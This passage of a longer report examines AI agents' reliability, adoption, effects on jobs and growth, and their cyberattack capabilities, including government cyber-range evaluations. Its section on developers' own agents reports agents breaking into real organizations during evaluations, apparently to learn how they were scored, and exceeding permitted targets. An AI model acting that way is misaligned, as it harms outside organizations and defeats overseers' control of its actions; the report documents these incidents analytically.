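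Agents also lack context. Two tests of paid work in autumn 2025 gave very different results. OpenAI's GDPval used tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared the work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the human professionals. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that models did well when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations that involve guessing what a client wants or building relationships over time. About a month later, the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety reported on agents attempting whole freelance projects. The best agent delivered acceptable work on only 2.5% of them (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

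Missing context can't explain all of the difference between these two results. The freelance projects also included product design and game development, and their judges asked whether a client would accept the work rather than whether it was as good as a professional's. Both tests predate today's models, but they show that a model can nearly match experts on well-specified tasks and still be almost useless for finishing projects.

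Newer models have not closed this gap entirely, since even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more impressed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes how Fable turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console from a single prompt and invented six games for it. He considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but warns that it still falls well short in parts of many tasks. Any clever game would have satisfied Mollick, whereas employers usually need something specific.

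Somebody also has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes the whole task whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) · t

An agent saves time only if its success rate is greater than the time spent explaining and checking divided by the time the person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task with 40 minutes of explaining and checking, the threshold is 22%. At a success rate of 25%, the person saves about five minutes on average. At 46% the saving is 43 minutes, and at 79% it is an hour and 42 minutes. Agents can therefore be worth using even if they fail more than half the time, as long as checking is quick. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, even a very good agent saves little time.

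Work that looks finished can be especially time-consuming to check. TechRadar reports that apparently complete assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Often somebody other than the person who used the AI has to fix the work. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, 40% said that in the past month they had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. The organizations put the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, but this figure relies on people's own estimates.

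Errors that nobody catches can later take more time to repair than was saved in total. If 2% of the three-hour tasks above contain a hidden mistake that takes 40 hours to repair, repairs add an average of 48 minutes per task, which is more than the 43 minutes saved at a success rate of 46%. Benchmarks score a harmless failure and a disastrous one the same, so they give little idea of this risk.

Errors also accumulate when one task depends on another. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that an agent can't work independently if it is unreliable at any one step. Suppose a research project requires an agent to build infrastructure, launch a training run, monitor it, analyze the results and report them. At OpenAI's success rates, and if failures are independent, the agent completes all five steps only about 5% of the time. If a person builds the infrastructure and launches the run, the agent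 completes the other three steps 32% of the time. Dividing the work this way may raise output sooner than waiting for a model that can do everything.

### How fast work can change around AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that diffusion, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI affects the economy. A new method has to become a usable product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work, which is slower still. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged their factories and retrained their workers, which took decades. Organizations also have good reason to move slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be very harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still expect it to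 have large effects over decades.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people other than software developers. The share of individual users who asked at least once for work that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

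But the number of users is weak evidence of how much their work has changed. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, but most don't. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since OpenAI's staff have the strongest incentives and the most help. Everyone who wrote the study was an OpenAI employee or paid contractor, but uneven use elsewhere is not a flattering finding for the company.

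An important objection to the comparison with electricity is that agents can do some of the work of fitting themselves into a company, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Agents can connect old software to new, convert files, write instructions and answer employees' questions. Mollick's keyboard had no public instructions that he knew of, so Fable worked out how to use it by reading the code of the two programs that control it. Many companies depend on old, badly documented software that poses the same kind of problem. About 27% of Codex users already use "skills", reusable instructions for complex tasks, so others don't have to explain the same work again. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments reported that attendance fell as people turned to agents, and one team stopped holding them.

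As in AI research, the parts of the work that agents can't speed up limit the total gain. Suppose a company needs three years to reorganize around AI, and spends 60% of that time on software and data and the rest on negotiations, approvals and training. If agents make the software and data work five times as fast, the reorganization still takes just under 19 months. Agents can draft a new contract or safety procedure, but managers, staff and regulators still have to agree to it.

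Companies can also change jobs to suit the agents. Coey argues that today's job descriptions reflect what made sense before AI, and that firms may have a strong incentive to make work less messy and easier to divide into tasks. Doing so could let firms use imperfect agents sooner, but it is the slow organizational change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Many jobs will be hard to change this way because they consist of much more than computer tasks. In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, Mollick gives the example of his own job, which includes teaching and supporting students as well as research and paperwork.

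At OpenAI, nearly everyone uses agents and money is hardly an obstacle, yet agents still fail at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, so gains in real work also depend on better models. Many other firms have yet to use agents even for the kinds of work where agents already succeed most of the time. Those firms could keep gaining from existing models for years, even if no better ones arrived.

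## Effects on firms and jobs

A firm whose employees work faster can produce more with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer people. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much time AI saves, which tasks are left for people, and how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

### How automating some tasks changes a job

Suppose AI makes 60% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Ten hours of work would then take 4.6 hours, four of them spent on the unchanged tasks, so the whole job would be about 2.2 times faster.

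AI has replaced human labor in the tasks it speeds up, so each unit of output needs 54% less human labor. The remaining tasks now take up 87% of the employee's time instead of 40%, and she completes 2.2 times as many of them. Her value to the firm depends mostly on how well she does them.

If labor is the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 54%. Whether the firm still needs as many employees then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price.

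| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 32% fewer |
| 1 | 2.2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as high | 47% more |

The same tool can cut jobs by a third in one trade and increase them by nearly half in another. Few people would file more tax returns if accountants charged half as much, but many companies have software projects they can't afford at today's prices.

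### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey of 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI much more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence*, averaged six surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so the older, much lower figures aren't comparable.

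Around the start of 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to a Census working paper cited in *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. The share of workers is higher because large firms use AI more.

Other surveys have found much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a rate of 86% among small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training program. Owners who sign up for such a program are probably more interested in new methods than most.

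These percentages don't measure how much work has changed, because a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its accounting around AI agents or one employee has asked a chatbot to edit a letter. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### Much more code, slightly more software

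In programming, AI has sped up writing code far more than the tasks around it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared their later activity. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%.

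The gains were smaller for finished products. Developers with AI started 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't rise. Some of the new apps may have taken users from old ones.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, the standard formula for that elasticity is

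Y = (½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A the work done by AI and H the work done by people, all starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8, which is 180% more, increases output by 24%. Raising it without limit increases output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases. The study can't entirely rule out that developers adopt agents just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tools look more productive than they are.

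Human review can fall behind when AI writes most of a company's code. Before a company accepts a pull request (a proposed change to its code), another developer normally checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a mandate to double output. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and their number grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number accepted or rejected without any human review grew about ninefold.

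The company kept up mainly by bypassing its human reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI took 22% longer from start to finish than others of the same size by the same developer, though they may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Developers undid 1.4 times as many changes as before while submitting 1.8 times as many, so the share they had to undo fell, but this measure of quality counts only mistakes that somebody noticed.

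The need to check AI's output also limits the gains outside software. In a European Central Bank survey, 56% of people who used AI at work said they got more done. The rest most often blamed the time needed to check and correct the results, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*.

### The 19% gap among young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any given month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compared employment by age group since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

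Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

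About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 2%. Employment in exposed jobs fell mostly because employers hired fewer beginners. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before.

Several details suggest that AI is a cause of the gap. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, but not where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Young workers in exposed jobs also did worst in the states that use Claude most.

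Another reason for caution is that the most exposed occupations lost 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only nine after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the smaller number is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, so adjusting for it hides some of the effect. The data can't separate these two cases well, because almost no occupations have many graduates and little exposure.

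The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points at ADP's clients but only two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, so young people may have found similar work at smaller or newer firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

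Pay hasn't changed the way employment has. The study found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though it didn't cover bonuses or shares. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or opposing effects may be offsetting each other. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automating the simple parts of a job can raise its pay, while automating the expert parts can lower it. If both happen at once, average pay might barely change.

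### Remote work and the timing of the decline

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in entry-level hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Entry-level hiring fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that announced a move to remote or hybrid work early in the pandemic now hire fewer beginners. This is plausible, since beginners need the most help from colleagues and get less of it when working remotely.

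In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. AI can't have started the decline, then, though it could have continued for a different reason. In ADP's data, AI-exposed jobs for young workers rose sharply during the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022 they had returned to their 2018 and 2019 level relative to other jobs, and they have since fallen another 17 points.

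Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work directly, which lowered their estimate only from 18 points to 15. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They think the two studies disagree because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler rely on online professional profiles and job postings and measure seniority by role, whereas payroll records show actual employment and age.

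The two explanations may also depend on each other. Firms that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later, and Deming argues that remote work had already broken junior office jobs into separate tasks that a machine could take over. If so, dividing the decline between remote work and AI would make little sense.

Unemployment among new graduates has risen gradually, and there are good reasons not to attribute the rise to AI. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, puts the rate at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. Employ America shows that graduates' advantage in the job market had been eroding since the 2010s, and EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment rose for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are more exposed to AI.

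These figures can rule out a sudden collapse in work for graduates, but not the pattern in ADP's data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop still counts as employed. Young people without degrees are also a flawed comparison group, because many work in exposed jobs such as clerk or receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed jobs also did worse among occupations that employ few graduates.

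### Evidence from Europe and Canada

Most of these studies measure whether AI could do a job's tasks, not whether an employer uses it. Danish records show which firms do. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at other firms. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time positions, which hired less but didn't lay off more people. Employment at these small firms was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations.

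This is the most direct evidence that using AI leads firms to hire less, but firms choose when to adopt it. A small firm might buy AI tools during a period of fast growth that was about to end anyway, so its growth would have slowed with or without AI. Adopters were also too few to affect national employment. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs overall, but firms' own use of AI accounted for only about a quarter of the loss.

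Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, written for the French central bank in October 2026, that firms in France had cut permanent hires of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively was no different from elsewhere, partly because fewer people were leaving.

French job vacancies suggest a broader effect. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports an analysis by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory covering the third quarter of 2026. Among jobs in the same sector, vacancies had grown 12.4% less since ChatGPT's release for every ten percentage points of additional exposure to AI. This relationship did not exist before ChatGPT. Unlike the ADP gap, the shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level ones. But vacancies may go unfilled,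 and companies can recruit without registering them at the public employment agency, which supplied the data. Firms also have fewer posts to advertise when few employees leave.

Germany's ifo Institute reported in November that the number of 20- to 24-year-olds working full time in highly exposed occupations had fallen from about 279,000 to 239,000 since late 2022, or 14%. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. The 14% is a drop in headcount, whereas ADP's 19% is measured relative to less exposed jobs. Some of the German decline may reflect smaller age groups and longer education.

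Two official bodies found no particular effect of AI on young workers. Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at which occupations actually use AI and found that hiring had slowed since 2022 by similar proportions for young and middle-aged workers. Statistics Canada found that the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI, the reverse of the American pattern, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Both studies group together everyone aged 15 to 29, so their averages could hide a problem confined to people in their first office job.

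The evidence that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some office jobs is therefore reasonably strong, and the Danish records add to it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, and no national data show widespread job losses.

### What employers report and expect

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers for *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026. Among those using AI, 39% had added staff over the past year and 11% had cut staff, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Only 9% of those that cut staff said AI was the main reason, or about 1% of all employers using AI. Employers that didn't use AI were about as likely to have cut staff, at 12%, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*. But where AI contributed to cuts, 47% of employers said the cuts had fallen harder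 on people early in their careers, and 9% said the opposite.

In a survey by the law firm Littler, 28% of European executives, lawyers and personnel managers reported job cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" AI use. A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later counts in that figure, even if AI does none of the work yet.

In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, but 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. If that expectation is too high by the same proportion, about 17% will see a reduction.

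Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce jobs by 0.7%. In the earlier table's terms, they expect sales to grow, but by less than productivity.

### Why economists disagree about growth and wages

Predictions of AI's effect on the whole economy range from almost no effect to faster growth than any country has ever had. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise total productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He estimated that firms could profitably automate just under 5% of the economy's tasks in that time, with an average cost saving of about 14%, and multiplied the two figures. Both figures were based on evidence from before today's agents, but doubling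 both would still give a gain of less than 3% over the decade.

Economists who expect rapid growth start from a different share of tasks. Suppose that production needs every task in fixed proportions, and that machines do the automated tasks at no cost. If machines can do a share f of the tasks, people can all work on the rest, and output per worker rises to

1 / (1 − f)

times its original level. Automating the first 20% of tasks raises output by only a quarter. Going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold. If each step took a decade, growth would be about 2% a year during the first and 26% a year during the second. On this view, small effects so far are what one would expect even if very large ones are coming.

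Machines are scarce in reality, and that matters most for wages. A hypothetical economy has enough machines to do the work of nine people for every worker, and its wages and output per worker both start at 1.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| More than 90% | 10 | 1 |

Up to 90% automation, there are more than enough machines for the tasks they can do. People are the bottleneck, so their wages rise with output. Beyond 90%, there is more work that machines can do than machines to do it. People then compete with machines, and nobody will pay them more than a machine costs for the same work. Output is still ten times its original level, but nine tenths of it now goes to the owners of the machines. A real economy wouldn't switch this abruptly, because some human tasks would remain valuable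 for longer than others. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a similar result in a more detailed model, in which wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough but collapse once machines can do everything. Wages may fall earlier if automation outpaces the supply of machines.

While people are the bottleneck in production, output per worker rises only when machines become able to do new tasks. Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, output can grow as fast as the number of machines, even without more workers. An economy that could add 20% to its stock of machines every year would eventually grow by about 20% a year.

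The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an essential part of the work will stay human, and for how long. The elasticity of 0.25 in software supports those who expect modest gains, since even a large increase in AI-written code added little output while people still had to finish the product. But a human bottleneck doesn't have to last. The company that couldn't review its code fast enough gave much of the reviewing to AI within about a year. It would need better models to hand over the rest safely, and growth of 20% a year would also depend on better models.

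## Cyberattack, defence and biological misuse

Attacking and defending a computer network both involve a lot of programming, so agents that write software for firms can also help attackers and defenders. Which side gains more depends on which tasks still need people and how soon those who would misuse the strongest models get access to them.

### The stages of an attack

To get in, attackers search the internet for systems with known weaknesses, send employees deceptive messages (phishing) or try stolen passwords. Once inside, they move from machine to machine and take over accounts with more access until they reach the data or systems they want. Then they copy data, encrypt it and demand a ransom, or shut something down. Throughout the attack, they have to avoid setting off alarms.

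Defenders keep track of their systems, disconnect those that don't need the internet, fix flaws, watch for intruders and prepare to restore whatever gets damaged. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote-access services. The figure comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises organizations on cyber defence.

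AI saves the most labour in work that consists of searching, reading and writing. An agent can check thousands of systems for a known flaw or write each employee a different, convincing message. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

AI models have improved much less at staying hidden than at other hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model's hacking skills, found that Astra solved every task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85% on these. The two models scored 52% and 51% on evading detection, so defenders who monitor their networks closely still have an advantage, though a single comparison can't show how long it will last.

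AI helps defenders find flaws and read through network logs. But a hospital that has to restart its patient-record system to install a fix still needs to choose a safe time, and someone has to pay to replace any machine that can't be patched.

### The cyber time horizon and the 32-step attack

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models' time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that it can complete 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

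In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because the two models could already solve nearly all of the test's hardest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

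Short tasks also don't test whether a model can connect one step to the next. AISI therefore built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, an attacker with initial access must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to complete it.

A joint British and American test added Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, and with closed models. The results, including AISI's own, are:

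| Model | Average steps reached | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Strongest closed models by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar success rates. A model that completes the attack 45% of the time would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. GPT-5.5 completed the attack only twice in its first ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

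The gap between one completion and six is more informative, but a modest difference in reliability can produce it. If all 32 steps must succeed and each has the same chance of success, raising that chance from 93.1% to 98.4% raises the completion rate from 10% to 60%.

The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route that its designers built in. AISI's next range was much harder.

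### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company with valuable research to protect. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The simulation has no planted route to the target. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

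AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that both models had succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the results at 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were under about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be below one in 20.

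The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. An attacker can afford to fail often at these prices. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded against real companies, each success would cost about $17,000 in model use, far less than many ransom demands.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alarms, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations use. AISI also gave the models more access at the start than it intended, though they still had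 no login details.

Those advantages don't explain the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because larger budgets or human guidance could improve it.

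OpenAI had already rated both models' cyber capability as Critical, the highest level on its own risk scale. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal. Irregular's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may not contradict OpenAI's rating or AISI's result, because "hardened" covers many levels of protection and Zero Energy lacked active defenders. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he doesn't consider the test to be evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

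### Attacks that used AI

The first well-documented espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent took place in September 2025. Anthropic disclosed it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts, informed affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

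Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each intrusion. If human time were the only limit, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets as before. But Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, and outsiders can't confirm its estimate.

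International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Some interrupted services or gave attackers access they could use later. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that attackers without AI couldn't do, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

In the most prominent case in Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an attack on 26 November and took a range of services offline. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.

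Burnham called the attack AI-enabled, but the public evidence for that is thin. His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that the government hadn't disclosed how the attackers got in, what the AI did or which agency had concluded that AI was involved. Canada made a similar claim about an attack on its export-permit system. Both attacks caused real disruption, but investigators haven't published enough to show how much of it AI caused.

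### When the developers' own agents attacked

Some of the best evidence of what agents can do to real systems comes from accidents during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later paused some training.

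At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations since April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

AISI had a similar problem in a test that began on 25 July, when agents went beyond the permitted targets in 19 cases. According to OpenAI, two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls and began real-time monitoring. AISI was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

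Nobody had asked these agents to attack outsiders, so protecting against criminals isn't enough. But the evaluations did assign them hacking tasks, and developers often disable safeguards for such tests, so the incidents don't show how often an agent doing bookkeeping or customer service would attack anything.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Both sides can use AI to find flaws in software, and better tools may help either. In a simple model, a program has N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, defenders independently find a share d, and defenders fix a share f of those they find. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then

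N · a · (1 − d · f)

For a program with 100 flaws and two sides with equally good tools, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

As the tools for finding flaws improve, defenders' position first gets worse and then better. With near-perfect tools, attackers have almost no usable flaws left if defenders fix everything they find, but more than twice as many as at the start if defenders fix only 80%.

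Defenders could have a lasting advantage because developers have the full source code, can search it for flaws before release and can fix a flaw once for every customer. They can also get legal access to the strongest models. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders further. AISI reports that defenders have already made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

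One counterargument is that companies that accept AI-written code without human review may introduce new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones. Better software also does little to stop attackers who use stolen passwords or trick employees, which are two of the four common ways in. A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it can help attackers work out what the flaw was.

Faster attacks leave defenders less time to install fixes. Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, attackers reach a given vulnerable system after 30 days on average, with the same chance each day. A company that takes three days to install the fix has about a 10% chance of being attacked first. If AI cuts the average to three days, that chance rises to 63%, and the company would have to install the fix within about seven hours to bring it back to 10%. The NCSC now advises organizations to fix vulnerabilities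 within hours instead of days.

Many systems can't be fixed by that deadline, and some never are. Energy companies, for example, run old equipment that was not designed to connect to the internet. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes longstanding weaknesses in British organizations to "tech on the cheap". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the agency advises taking systems offline if nobody can scan, fix or monitor them. That is practical for a forgotten server but much harder for a machine that controls a water supply.

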